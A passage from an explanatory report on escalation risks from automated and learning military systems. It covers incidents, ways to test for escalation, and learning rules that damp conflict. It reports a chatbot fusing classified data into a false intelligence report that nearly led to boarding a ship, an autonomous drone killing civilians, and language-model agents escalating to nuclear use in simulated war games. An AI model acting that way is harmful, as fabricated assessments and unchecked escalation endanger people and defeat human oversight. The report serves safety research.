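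Voters do not make the decisions in a crisis, but Schneider had found a similar pattern in war games played at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 (*Cyber and Crisis Escalation*, 2017). The officials and experts who played were reluctant to launch cyber attacks before fighting had begun, and they seldom responded with force to cyber attacks on their own side.

This restraint is somewhat reassuring because decision speed matters most in cyber operations. Two automated systems might exchange a hundred rounds of cyberattacks in a few minutes without either government wanting to respond with a missile. But these studies observed restraint in people, and an automated system will show it only if its designers build it in or training produces it. A system that ranks attacks purely by damage would ignore the distinction that Kreps and Schneider's respondents made. The finding also may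 not extend to a cyberattack on nuclear command systems, because the victim would fear what might come next as well as the damage already done.

### A Chinese ship and a false report

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that caused alarm across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

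According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the conclusion look like ordinary analysis.

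The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, did not immediately respond.

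One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". That is possible, but war would also have required China to respond to the boarding with force and the United States to escalate in turn. A similar dispute in 1993 ended without fighting. The United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces followed it for weeks. An inspection in a Saudi port found no such ingredients. AI played no part in that error, so what was new in 2026 was how easily one analyst could produce a false conclusion and make it look authoritative.

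The incident involved one chatbot, which gave false information to a human chain of command. No opposing system responded to the chatbot, so this was not a spiral between two learning systems. If the boarding had gone ahead, it would have been a deliberate act based on a mistake. Johnson warns that false assessments of this kind blur the distinction between deliberate and unintentional escalation.

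The case offers evidence both for and against relying on human control. People caught the error in time because troops still had to reach the ship, but they had already accepted the report and sent aircraft. Schuler adds that US military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what the systems produce. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* that analysts fear careless integration of AI into defense systems could cause catastrophic miscalculations. An error like the one in this case could set off a flash war if it reached an automatic weapon instead of an official, but automatic weapons would then have to continue the escalation themselves.

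### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had apparently relied on AI to choose its final target.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarizes evidence about the drone from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. It flew in a group of about six, all transmitting no radio signals. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers, which store terrain images that can keep a drone on course. They said the code showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognize and attack.

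Operators are believed to have sent the drone toward a particular gas station and let it choose the exact target there. The system had reportedly learned to recognize propane tanks (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). The drone failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It is less certain how the drone selected its target, because the account comes from one side in the war and the Times did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Its reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Nvidia modules.

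The drone failed to reach its target, and no automated Ukrainian system appears to have provoked the failure or responded to it. The drone was trained to recognize objects before the flight, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that it learned from an opponent during the attack. Better software would not necessarily have saved lives, since a direct hit on propane tanks at a gas station might have killed more people.

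The strike does bear on one part of the flash-war argument. If a drone has no radio link, the enemy has no link to jam, but the drone's own commanders cannot recall it or otherwise intervene after launch. Jamming by defenders therefore gives attackers a reason to build weapons that nobody can recall, although neither side may have wanted such weapons to become common.

That is a kind of learning between opponents, but engineers do most of it, over months. Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Ukraine. Ukrainian forces, meanwhile, were testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza notes that both sides had previously used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target an operator had already chosen.

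### Secrecy and the missing case

There is no known public case of two opposing military systems that learned from each other and escalated a conflict by themselves. The Patriot errors, the Chinese ship and the Zaporizhzhia strike each involved automation on one side, and people or physical limits ended each episode before a second system became involved.

One reason may be that few militaries have yet deployed such systems where they could encounter each other. The autonomous drones in Ukraine were still experimental in mid-2026, and a weapon that keeps learning while in use would be a step beyond them. The lack of a case is therefore weak evidence of how learning systems would behave if both sides used them widely.

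Secrecy is the other reason. To recognize a spiral, investigators would need records of what both systems detected and did, in order and timed to within a fraction of a second. They would also need successive versions of the software to show that either side's policy had changed. Enemies do not share such records, and each may classify its own. The public learned about the Chinese ship only months later, from anonymous sources, and about the drone's software only because some of the drones failed to explode. Cyber operations often leave no public trace.

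The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that no such spiral has occurred. Suppose someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that one had already occurred, and a 30 percent chance that it would have become public if it had. Learning that no case is public should lower their estimate only to about 7 percent. Even a government involved in such a spiral might not know it, because its records could show only repeated enemy attacks and its own system's defensive responses.

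## Testing a system against opponents its designers have not seen

When two governments keep their software secret, neither can run the two systems together to check for an escalation spiral. Each can measure only how its own system responds, but the feedback gain depends on how both systems respond.

Suppose A's system sends 1.3 boats for each boat it meets. A's engineers test it against a stand-in opponent that sends 0.7, which gives a gain of 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so disturbances die out and the system passes. B's system sends 1.2 boats for each boat it meets, and it passes against a stand-in that sends 0.8, with a gain of 0.96. When the two real systems meet, the gain is 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56, so disturbances grow.

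A's engineers would learn more by dividing 1 by their own system's ratio. The result is 0.77, which means the system is safe only against opponents that send fewer than 0.77 boats for each boat they meet. The engineers can calculate this limit without knowing anything about B, and their government can then judge whether B is likely to stay below it.

Testing a system against a copy of itself works if boats are the only thing either side can add. A system passes this test only if it answers each boat with less than one boat, so any two systems that pass have a gain below 1 when they face each other. The test can fail badly when there are several kinds of action. Suppose A's system answers each boat with 2 units of radio jamming and each unit of jamming with 0.1 boats. Against a copy, 10 boats draw 20 units of jamming, which draw 2 boats, so the gain is 0.2. B's system answers each boat with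 0.2 units of jamming and each unit of jamming with 1.5 boats, so its gain against a copy is 0.3. But when A and B face each other, 10 of B's boats draw 20 units of jamming from A, which draw 30 boats from B, so the gain is 3.

### Building unfamiliar opponents

A's engineers cannot borrow B's system, but they can train a varied set of substitutes, much as DeepMind trained AlphaStar against a league of other agents. They might vary the opponents' rewards, learning rules and equipment. To make the policies differ substantially, researchers sometimes reward each one for doing well with copies of itself and badly with the others. A varied population can reveal problems that many ordinary opponents would cause, but it will probably miss a strategy that none of the training rewards encourages.

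Engineers can instead train one opponent to expose a flaw in a frozen copy of their system. In a zero-sum game, they can reward it for lowering the system's payoff. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains why this goes wrong in other games, where the opponent learns to sabotage itself as well as the system. In the strait, it might immediately ram A's boats. Almost any system would respond badly to that, so the engineers would learn little about theirs.

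Lauffer and colleagues allow only rational opponents, meaning those whose policy is a best response to at least one policy the other side might play. In their small example, two players share a reward, and one player has an action that gives them both a reward of -1 whatever the other does. An unrestricted adversary always takes that action, so its partner can learn nothing useful. The rule excludes the action because it is never a best response. The adversary must then choose among actions that would make sense with some partner, and the other player can guarantee an average reward of at least 0.5 by playing each of its two actions half the time.

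To find such adversaries in larger games, Lauffer and colleagues train each one only to maximize its own reward, in a separate copy of the game where its partner is a helper agent called a manipulator. The manipulator uses opponent shaping, the technique behind LOLA, to steer the adversary toward a policy that exposes the tested system's flaws. The researchers then discard the manipulator. One variant looks for opponents that the tested system handles badly but a second agent handles well. For the strait, this would separate failures caused by flaws in A's system from failures against opponents with whom nobody could have kept the peace.

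This method's published comparisons with earlier methods come from cooperative games, which limits what they show about escalation. The method also excludes accidents, because a drone that strays off course is not playing a best response, so engineers should test blunders and malfunctions separately. They also need to reward the adversary for the outcome they fear, such as the number of boats both sides send, because the opponent that most reduces A's payoff may not cause the most escalation. If a search finds nothing, a better search may still succeed, as new attackers did against KataGo after nine rounds of defensive training.

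### The provocation test

A more direct test is to introduce a small provocation and measure whether the exchange grows or fades. Suppose engineers connect A's system to a substitute for B's, let the patrols settle, and add 10 boats to one side. The two systems then reply in turn with 11, 12.1 and 13.3 extra boats. The exchange is growing, because each reply is 1.1 times the one before. The gain is 1.1 per reply, or 1.21 per round of two replies.

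Patrols also vary for other reasons, such as weather. The engineers can remove much of this variation by running the simulation twice with the same random events, once with the provocation and once without, and subtracting one result from the other. A chaotic contest would also make the two runs diverge, even without escalation, so the engineers need to check that the total number of boats is rising.

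Several replies give a better estimate of the gain than one. If the count could be wrong by 2 boats, the gain estimated from the first reply alone would be between 0.9 and 1.3, so the exchange could be growing or shrinking. With the same error in the third reply, the estimate would be between 1.04 and 1.15, which is entirely above 1, so the exchange would be growing.

When the two systems respond differently, comparing each reply with the one just before it can hide escalation. If A's system sends 1.2 times what it receives and the substitute sends 0.9 times, a provocation of 10 draws replies of 12, 10.8, 12.96 and 11.66. Each system's reply is 1.08 times its previous one, so the exchange is growing even though the replies alternately rise and fall.

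One provocation also tests only one size and one kind of action. A system might send 0.8 boats per boat against small patrols and 1.5 against large ones, in which case the escalation from 10 extra boats would fade, but 40 might set off a runaway. Engineers should repeat the test with larger patrols, jamming, radio silence and anything else the system can detect. Language models need many repeats of each test because they often answer the same prompt differently. Jensen and colleagues also recommend shuffling the order of the options and varying the countries involved.

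### Changing the settings and leaving learning on

Some pairs of systems are calm at one setting and unstable at a slightly different one. To find such points, engineers can sweep through a range of learning rates, delays and amounts of noise. Suppose each side wants 10 boats plus half the number the other side has, and each day moves its patrol some fraction of the way toward that target. Both patrols rest at 20. If one side somehow gets a lead of 10 boats, the time the lead takes to disappear depends on the fraction:

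| Daily adjustment, as a fraction of the gap | Time for a 10-boat lead to fall below 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days |
| 1.0 | 4 days |
| 1.2 | 11 days |
| 1.3 | 45 days |
| 1.4 | Never: the lead swings back and forth, growing by 10 percent a day |

A fraction above 1 means that each side overshoots its target. The contest becomes unstable at 4/3, but the recovery time lengthens well before that, so engineers can detect the approaching instability without crossing the threshold. Noise matters most when a contest has a dividing line between containment and runaway, because a random push can carry it across.

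The number of runs in a parameter sweep grows quickly. Testing ten values each of learning rate, delay and noise for both systems means running a million combinations, and the results still apply only to the pair of systems simulated.

These short tests will not reveal slow changes in a system that keeps learning in use. If learning raised both systems' ratios from 0.9 by 0.1 percent a day, the gain would pass 1 after 106 days, but a 30-day trial would end with the gain at 0.86, and every disturbance would have died out. Engineers can find the problem by running the simulation for much longer, or by measuring the ratio each week to see whether it is rising.

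The opponent must keep learning in these runs too, because Garrido-Merchán's warning about frozen opponents applies to testing as well as training. The engineers should try their provocations on separate copies of the system with learning switched off, because the tests could otherwise teach the system new responses.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose engineers run n independent simulations and none of them runs away. If the chance of a runaway is p per run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3/n is the approximate 95 percent upper bound on the runaway rate. After 300 runs without a runaway, the engineers can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

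That may not be low enough. A system with a runaway rate of 0.5 percent would get through 300 runs without a runaway about 22 percent of the time, and would then run away, on average, five times in a thousand real encounters. The engineers would need three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million.

If the 300 runs used 30 opponents ten times each, the 1 percent bound applies only to the whole mixture. The bound for any single opponent is about 26 percent (3/n is slightly too high for so few runs), and there is no bound for an opponent outside the sample. B's government will not pick its system at random from A's list, and if it has studied A's system, it may choose a behavior that A's engineers left out.

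Retraining similarly weakens the evidence. Three hundred independent runs of one trained version show how that version behaves, but they cover only one result of the training process. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous policy, the next version could have one.

Testers can search for an opponent that triggers runaway escalation, or they can count how often escalation runs away against a random sample of opponents. Finding one such opponent proves that a runaway is possible, but not that it is likely. The count gives an estimate of how likely a runaway is with ordinary opponents, though the sample may never include an opponent that triggers one.

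### What to record besides reward

Developers usually watch the reward to see whether training has settled. In a contest, the reward can stay flat while the policies change completely. If B's boats choose between the northern and southern channels by tossing a fair coin, A earns an average of zero whichever channel it chooses. A's policy could drift from always north to always south without changing its average reward.

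Reward can also stay flat during runaway escalation. Suppose each system receives a reward of 1 on days when it has the larger patrol and 0 on other days. If both patrols grow from 10 boats to 100 while the systems alternate daily in having the larger one, each system's average reward stays at 0.5.

Engineers should record the number of boats on both sides, including the peaks, and how long disturbances take to die out. They should also put the system through the same set of situations at regular intervals and record the probability of each action. A rise in the chance of firing from one in a million to one in ten thousand would show up in these records long before anyone saw a shot. Tests against opponents saved from earlier in training can reveal a hidden decline like that of the pursuing drones. Keeping each version of the policy lets engineers find out later when a dangerous response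 first appeared.

### What official rules require

The main US rule on testing autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for realistic tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version also mentioned adaptive adversaries, but said that testing would "ensure" that weapons would work as anticipated against them. The 2023 text also requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior".

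A tester could reasonably take these words to include provocation tests against a learning opponent. But the directive does not mention escalation between two systems. It is mainly meant to prevent unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. A flash war could escalate without an unintended engagement on either side if every shot hit a target that a commander had authorized.

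The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. This might still interrupt a spiral, but only if commanders set those limits with an exchange of fire in mind. The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover patrol boats without weapons or the automated cyber exchanges in which fast decisions matter most.

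The directive is stronger on retesting. After a weapon's initial operational tests, further changes must undergo appropriate testing to make sure critical safety features have not degraded. A weapon that needed approval from senior officials needs it again if its algorithms or an adversary's expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. So a new version of B's system could require a new review of A's even if A's engineers had changed nothing. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not explain how to treat a weapon that learns in use. Such a weapon arguably changes every day, and officials could hardly review it that often.

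Even ordinary updates make this testing harder. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out that militaries have good reason to retrain their systems on recent battlefield data, but testing the result can take longer than building the next version. They add that small changes in training data can alter a system's behavior in ways that are hard to understand. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies to review a weapon throughout its development instead of starting when it is nearly ready. That could shorten the delay, but the advisers would not have B's system to test against either. Engineers could automatically run a short set of provocation tests on every new version and keep the resource-intensive searches for larger changes.

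On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It also called for standard AI testing methods within 120 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would offset them if the new rules shortened testing. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, which was due by 3 September. Later that month, Wood and Hamilton described the directive's senior review as a current requirement.

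Written rules also depend on people to apply them. Officials told a congressional watchdog that weapons projects using AI do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office responsible for overseeing them had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

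The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies these risks but cannot impose tests on governments. Its study *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) surveys the dangers of military AI and treats escalation, including unintentional escalation, as one of three main risks to global security. Puscas notes that some AI systems learn and adapt, so their risks can change over time. This is a reason to retest them, although the study sets no testing standard. The study is meant to prepare for talks on confidence-building measures, which are steps such as verification and information exchange that reduce mistrust between states.

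### Could rivals test their systems together?

A joint test would solve the central problem by measuring the gain of the actual pair. A and B could give their systems to a neutral laboratory, which would run them against each other in a simulated strait. However, an attacker also needs access to a system to test against it. The researchers who beat KataGo found its weaknesses by training against it, and B could use a joint test to look for maneuvers that confuse A's boats.

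Even the result reveals something about the other side's system. If the laboratory reports a gain of 1.08 and A knows that its own system sends 1.2 boats per boat, A can divide 1.08 by 1.2 and learn that B's system sends 0.9. The laboratory could instead report only whether the gain was below 1. A would then learn that B's ratio was above 0.83, but could narrow the figure down by repeating the test with different versions of its own system. The two sides would therefore have to limit the number of tests, and each would need assurance that the other had submitted the system it actually used.

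The two governments could avoid handing over software by each promising to limit its response. If A and B both promise to send no more than 0.9 boats for each boat they meet, the gain cannot exceed 0.81. Each side can test its own system against this limit in private. But a rival would learn from the promise how mild the response to a larger patrol will be, which a government that relies on deterrence may not want to reveal. The promise also covers only boats, so the two systems could still escalate through jamming. And each side would have to trust that the other's next software update kept to the limit.

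## Changing how agents learn and respond so that conflict dies down

Designers can build damping into a system by changing how it learns or how it responds to an attack, whereas a promise to send no more than 0.9 boats for each boat met restrains it from outside. Much of the theory on learning starts from the game f(x,y) = xy, in which ordinary learning steps move both sides steadily away from the equilibrium.

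### Looking one step ahead

In that game, A moves x to lower xy and B moves y to raise it. An extragradient step corrects the outward drift. Each side first works out where an ordinary step of size η would take them both:

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx

It then goes back to the starting point and moves in the direction that would be best at the trial point:

x → x − ηy′, y → y + ηx′

Substituting the first pair of equations into the second gives x → (1 − η²)x − ηy and y → (1 − η²)y + ηx. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

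(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴.

When η is 0.1, the squared distance is multiplied by 0.9901 at each step. Garrido-Merchán works through the same example and gets a factor of 0.995 per step for the distance itself. After 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 of its starting value, and after 1,000 steps it is less than 1 percent. The best direction has turned inward at the trial point, which is a little further round the circle, and using that direction is enough to reverse the spiral. The method fails if η is above 1, because the factor is then above 1 too.

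Korpelevich proposed the method in 1976 and proved that it converges in games of this type, according to *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019). But it is awkward for rivals to use because both sides have to try a step without committing to it. B's navy would have to show A how it would learn from a day of patrols that never took place.

Optimistic updates replace the rehearsal with an assumption that the slope each agent faces will change by the same amount in the next step as it did in the last. If the slope was 0.8 one step ago and is 1.0 now, the agent acts as if it were 1.2. From the same start and with the same step size, this also reduces the distance to about 0.61 in 100 steps, and each agent only has to remember one old slope.

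Both results assume that both sides use the correction. If A uses either correction while B takes ordinary steps, A's inward pull roughly cancels B's outward drift, and the pair circles at about its starting distance.

### Penalties and uneven learning rates

Regularization adds a penalty for moving away from a neutral policy. In the xy game, A could add μx²/2 to the quantity it minimizes, where μ is the weight of the penalty. Its step becomes x → x − η(y + μx), so x is always pulled back toward zero. This table gives the distance after 100 steps of size 0.1, as a multiple of the starting distance:

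| Learning rule | Both sides use it | Only A uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 1.64 | – |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | About 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | About 1 |
| Penalty with weight 0.2 | 0.22 | About 0.6 |

A penalty thus works even if B does nothing to help. (Opponent shaping, in which A allows for its own effect on B's learning, leads A to exactly the same steps in this game as the penalty in the table.)

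The drawback is that a penalty can move the resting point. In the game f(x,y) = (x − 1)(y − 1), the equilibrium is x = y = 1. If both sides pay a penalty of weight 0.1 for moving away from zero, they settle at about x = 1.09 and y = 0.89. If only A pays it, x settles at exactly 1 and y at 0.9. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* that when only one side of a two-player zero-sum game is penalized, that side still learns an equilibrium policy, provided the penalty is below a threshold that depends on the game. The other side's policy may end up slightly off equilibrium. Their proof assumes that the other side keeps taking ordinary gradient steps, which a real opponent might not do.

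Another approach changes the speed of learning. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) proposed "win or learn fast", in which an agent learns slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. In the xy game, the losing side's number is always moving toward zero and the winning side's number is moving away from it, so the rule speeds up the movement toward zero and slows the movement away. If the fast rate is twice the slow rate and the steps are very small, each trip round the equilibrium cuts the distance from it to a quarter of what it was, or to half if only one side follows the rule.

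*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Bowling and Veloso proved convergence for all two-player, two-action games, including general-sum games. The proof assumes that both sides use the rule, and it defines winning as doing better than at equilibrium, which an agent can check only if it knows the equilibrium. A practical version instead compares the current policy with the agent's average past policy. This version settles at the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, while the same algorithm with a constant learning rate does not, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026). The evidence for larger problems is experimental. Bowling tested a version on a card game with far too many states to list and on a contest between robots in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (2003).

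Rivals can also learn at permanently different speeds. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) studied zero-sum games whose state changes with the players' actions. They proved that two agents converge to equilibrium if both use policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, and one learns much more slowly than the other. To apply this, rival navies would have to decide which of them would learn more slowly.

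### Where the guarantees stop

The proofs for optimistic and extragradient learning mostly cover zero-sum games. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) extends them to harmonic games, a wider class that allows any number of players and payoffs that need not add up to a constant. In a harmonic game, one can give each player's actions positive weights so that, for every combination of actions, the weighted gains and losses from switching cancel out. The contest over the northern and southern channels is harmonic, because whenever one side would gain 2 by switching channels, the other would lose 2.

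The game of light and heavy patrols is not harmonic, because when both patrols are light, each country would gain by switching to heavy ones, and no positive weights can make two gains cancel. So even this extension does not cover the simplest model of an arms race.

Convergence can also take too long to matter. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges in two-player zero-sum games, unlike the ordinary version. But Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that it becomes extremely slow when the equilibrium uses some action only rarely. Play then spends long periods near the boundary, where even large changes in the tallies hardly move the probabilities, so each step removes very little of the remaining error. In a military contest, the rare action might well be the violent one. Abe and colleagues point out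 that noise can also stop optimistic methods from converging when agents have to estimate slopes from data, as any agent in the field must.

Outside zero-sum games, optimism does not always prevent runaway growth. In *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, de Montbrun and Renault (2022) identify a class of general-sum games with unlimited actions in which either play converges to an equilibrium or both players' payoffs grow exponentially without limit. They interpret the second case as cooperation, which is reasonable because both sides keep gaining.

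Looking ahead speeds up runaway escalation, which has no rotation for it to remove. Suppose two equal rivals' patrols grow by 20 percent a round. An extragradient step first computes a trial patrol, 1.2 times the current one. It then adds to the current patrol the growth that would occur at the trial size, which is 20 percent of 1.2, or 0.24. The patrols now grow by 24 percent a round, so after 12 rounds they are about 13 times their original size instead of 9.

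Penalties can stop a runaway. In the earlier arms race with k = l = 1.2 and a = b = 1, a penalty on a country's own armaments adds its weight to that country's restraint. If both countries adopt one, any weight above 0.2 stops the race. If only A does, the weight must be above 0.44, because A's added restraint has to make up for B's lack of a penalty. With a weight of 1 on A's side and grievances of 1 on both, A settles at 3.9 and B at 5.7. A would then be permanently less armed than B, which its government may refuse to accept.

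### Exploration and longer look-ahead

In most conflicts, today's actions change the situation that both sides face tomorrow. Game theorists call such a contest a stochastic game. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study agents that use actor-critic learning in these games. Each agent has a critic, which estimates how valuable each action is, and an actor, which shifts the policy toward the better ones. A bonus for keeping the policy spread over several actions encourages the agent to explore.

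Let z be the logarithm of how many times likelier the agent is to choose one action than another, and let D be the difference in their estimated values. With μ as the weight on exploration, Geng and colleagues derive

dz/dt = D − μz.

Without exploration, an agent's preference for an action accumulates every past advantage and never fades. It has been proved that no equilibrium in which every action keeps some probability can then attract nearby policies. With exploration at rate μ, old advantages lose their influence over a time of about 1/μ. Forgetting provides the same kind of damping in randomly generated games. An equilibrium is stable exactly when μ is larger than the rate at which learning would otherwise amplify a small disturbance.

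They tested this on a two-state version of matching pennies, in which the players' roles reverse whenever the first player chooses heads. When the players weighted future rewards heavily and did not explore, learning was chaotic, and policies that started 0.001 apart soon diverged. With μ at 0.1, all ten starting points they sampled led to the equilibrium, where each player chooses heads half the time.

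Their second game is closer to the dispute over the strait. Two agents can cooperate or defect, and defection is always better in the short run. But any defection ruins the environment, and neither agent earns anything until it recovers, which has a 5 percent chance of happening each period. With little exploration (μ = 0.5), agents that began with strong preferences for defection stayed trapped in defection, and only about half of the starting policies led to cooperation. At μ = 1.5, all of them did. At still higher levels, exploration weakened the preference for cooperation too.

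Exploration helped because the environment already punished defection. Geng and colleagues note that exploration by itself does not favor cooperation. The agents in their model explored equally, so the results do not show what would happen if only one side explored.

A more practical danger is that an agent that explores in this way never gives any action a probability of zero. Suppose a patrol system can either patrol or fire, and firing is worth 5 less than patrolling. With μ at 1.5, the system would still fire about 3.4 percent of the time. Firing would have to be worth about 21 less for that probability to fall to one in a million. Designers who want exploration for its stabilizing effect should therefore confine it to reversible actions.

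Looking further ahead can also steady training in practice. Lauffer and colleagues found this with rational policy gradient, their November 2025 method for training rational opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the agents kept oscillating when the manipulator, a helper that steers their learning, looked only a few learning steps ahead. When it looked more than about eight steps ahead, they settled on choosing all three actions equally often. The method has not been proven to always converge. It also requires simulating the other agent's learning, which a developer can do when training both agents, but not when a foreign navy owns one of them.

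### Forgiving a mistaken attack

A system can learn well and still get into a feud because of how it responds. This can happen in the daily patrol game, with an attack in place of a heavy patrol, if both sides play tit-for-tat, the strategy that the LOLA agents learned. On Monday, A's system attacks by mistake. On Tuesday, B retaliates, while A holds back because B did not attack on Monday. On Wednesday, A retaliates for Tuesday, on Thursday B retaliates for Wednesday, and so on forever. Each side's average score is 2 a day instead of 3. One mistake has started a cycle of retaliation, but not a runaway, because the attacks never become more violent.

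Now suppose each side forgives any attack with probability 1/3. The first retaliation happens with probability 2/3, the second with 4/9, the third with 8/27, and so on. These probabilities sum to 2, which is the expected number of retaliations. If only A forgives, and A made the original mistake, the expected number is 5. One side can therefore end the feud alone, but it takes longer on average.

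Forgiveness can also contain a feud in which each reply is stronger than the last. If agents forgive a third of attacks and retaliate against the rest with 1.4 times the force, the average reply is 1.4 × 2/3, or about 0.93, times as strong as the attack, counting forgiven attacks as zero. The feud therefore dies out. If retaliation is more than 1.5 times as strong as the attack, forgiving a third of attacks is not enough. Almost every feud would still end, but the rare long ones would become so violent that the average damage would have no limit.

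In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied forgiveness among strategies that spread when they do well. Strict tit-for-tat helped cooperation get started among players who mostly defected, but a more generous version later replaced it. How generous a player can be without encouraging attacks depends on the payoffs. In the patrol game, a surprise attack gains the attacker 1 today. If the attacker holds back again tomorrow, it loses 3 unless the victim forgives. If the victim forgives at rate f, the attacker comes out ahead when 1 is more than 3(1 − f), so f must stay below 2/3 to deter the attack. In the standard version of the dilemma, an attacker gets 5 instead of 4, so the attack gains 2 and the limit is 1/3.

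Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod compared several remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). A version of tit-for-tat that forgave 10 percent of the time did very well against strategies designed without mistakes in mind. At that rate, a feud between two forgiving players would last nine retaliations on average. Against strategies that had adapted to mistakes, "contrite" tit-for-tat did even better. A contrite player that has attacked by accident does not answer the retaliation, so the feud ends after one reply.

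Aggressors can't exploit contrition, and it doesn't require messages. That is useful because the models in Payne's tournament never explained their accidents. But contrition works only if the player that made the mistake knows it did. If B's sensors report an attack that never happened, A has nothing to be contrite about and will see B's retaliation as unprovoked aggression. Random forgiveness still works in that case.

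But a hostile opponent can exploit forgiveness. Against a player that forgives a third of attacks, an opponent that attacks every day gets 2 a day instead of 1, while the forgiving side's payoff falls from 1 to 0.67. An opponent that wants the highest payoff would still prefer the 3 it could get from peace, but one that mainly wants to weaken its rival would not. If a surprise attack were worth 6 or more, no rate of forgiveness would be safe, because even certain retaliation would not outweigh the gain.

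Choosing the forgiveness rate is harder when the opponent learns. A designer sets the rate using an estimate of what the opponent values, but the opponent discovers from experience whether attacking benefits it. If the estimate is wrong, the opponent may learn to attack every day. Forgiveness should at least be random, because an opponent could quickly learn that a system ignores every third attack and save its worst attack for that one.

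### Calmer language models in a war game

Users can try to change a language-model agent's responses without retraining it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the war game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Eight simulated nations again acted for 14 days, starting from a scenario without conflict. The researchers ran each version ten times.

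They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They then left the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions:

| Version | Mean escalation score per nation |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Instruction to weigh aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 |
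| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 |

A third addition, a short summary of research on how conflicts escalate, lowered the score by only 8 percent. Asking the model to reason about de-escalation evidently lowered it more than giving the model facts about escalation. With that instruction, the model never used nuclear weapons, compared with about six times in the ten original runs.

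The temperature result fits the finding that models sometimes give extreme answers to questions they usually answer mildly. A low temperature makes those rare answers rarer. It would not help if a model's most likely answer was aggressive, because the model would then give that answer nearly every time.

On the last day, the scores were 11.1 for the original version, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction. The last two scores are about twice the 14-day averages for those versions, so the nations were apparently still escalating, though from a lower level, and a longer game might also have ended badly.

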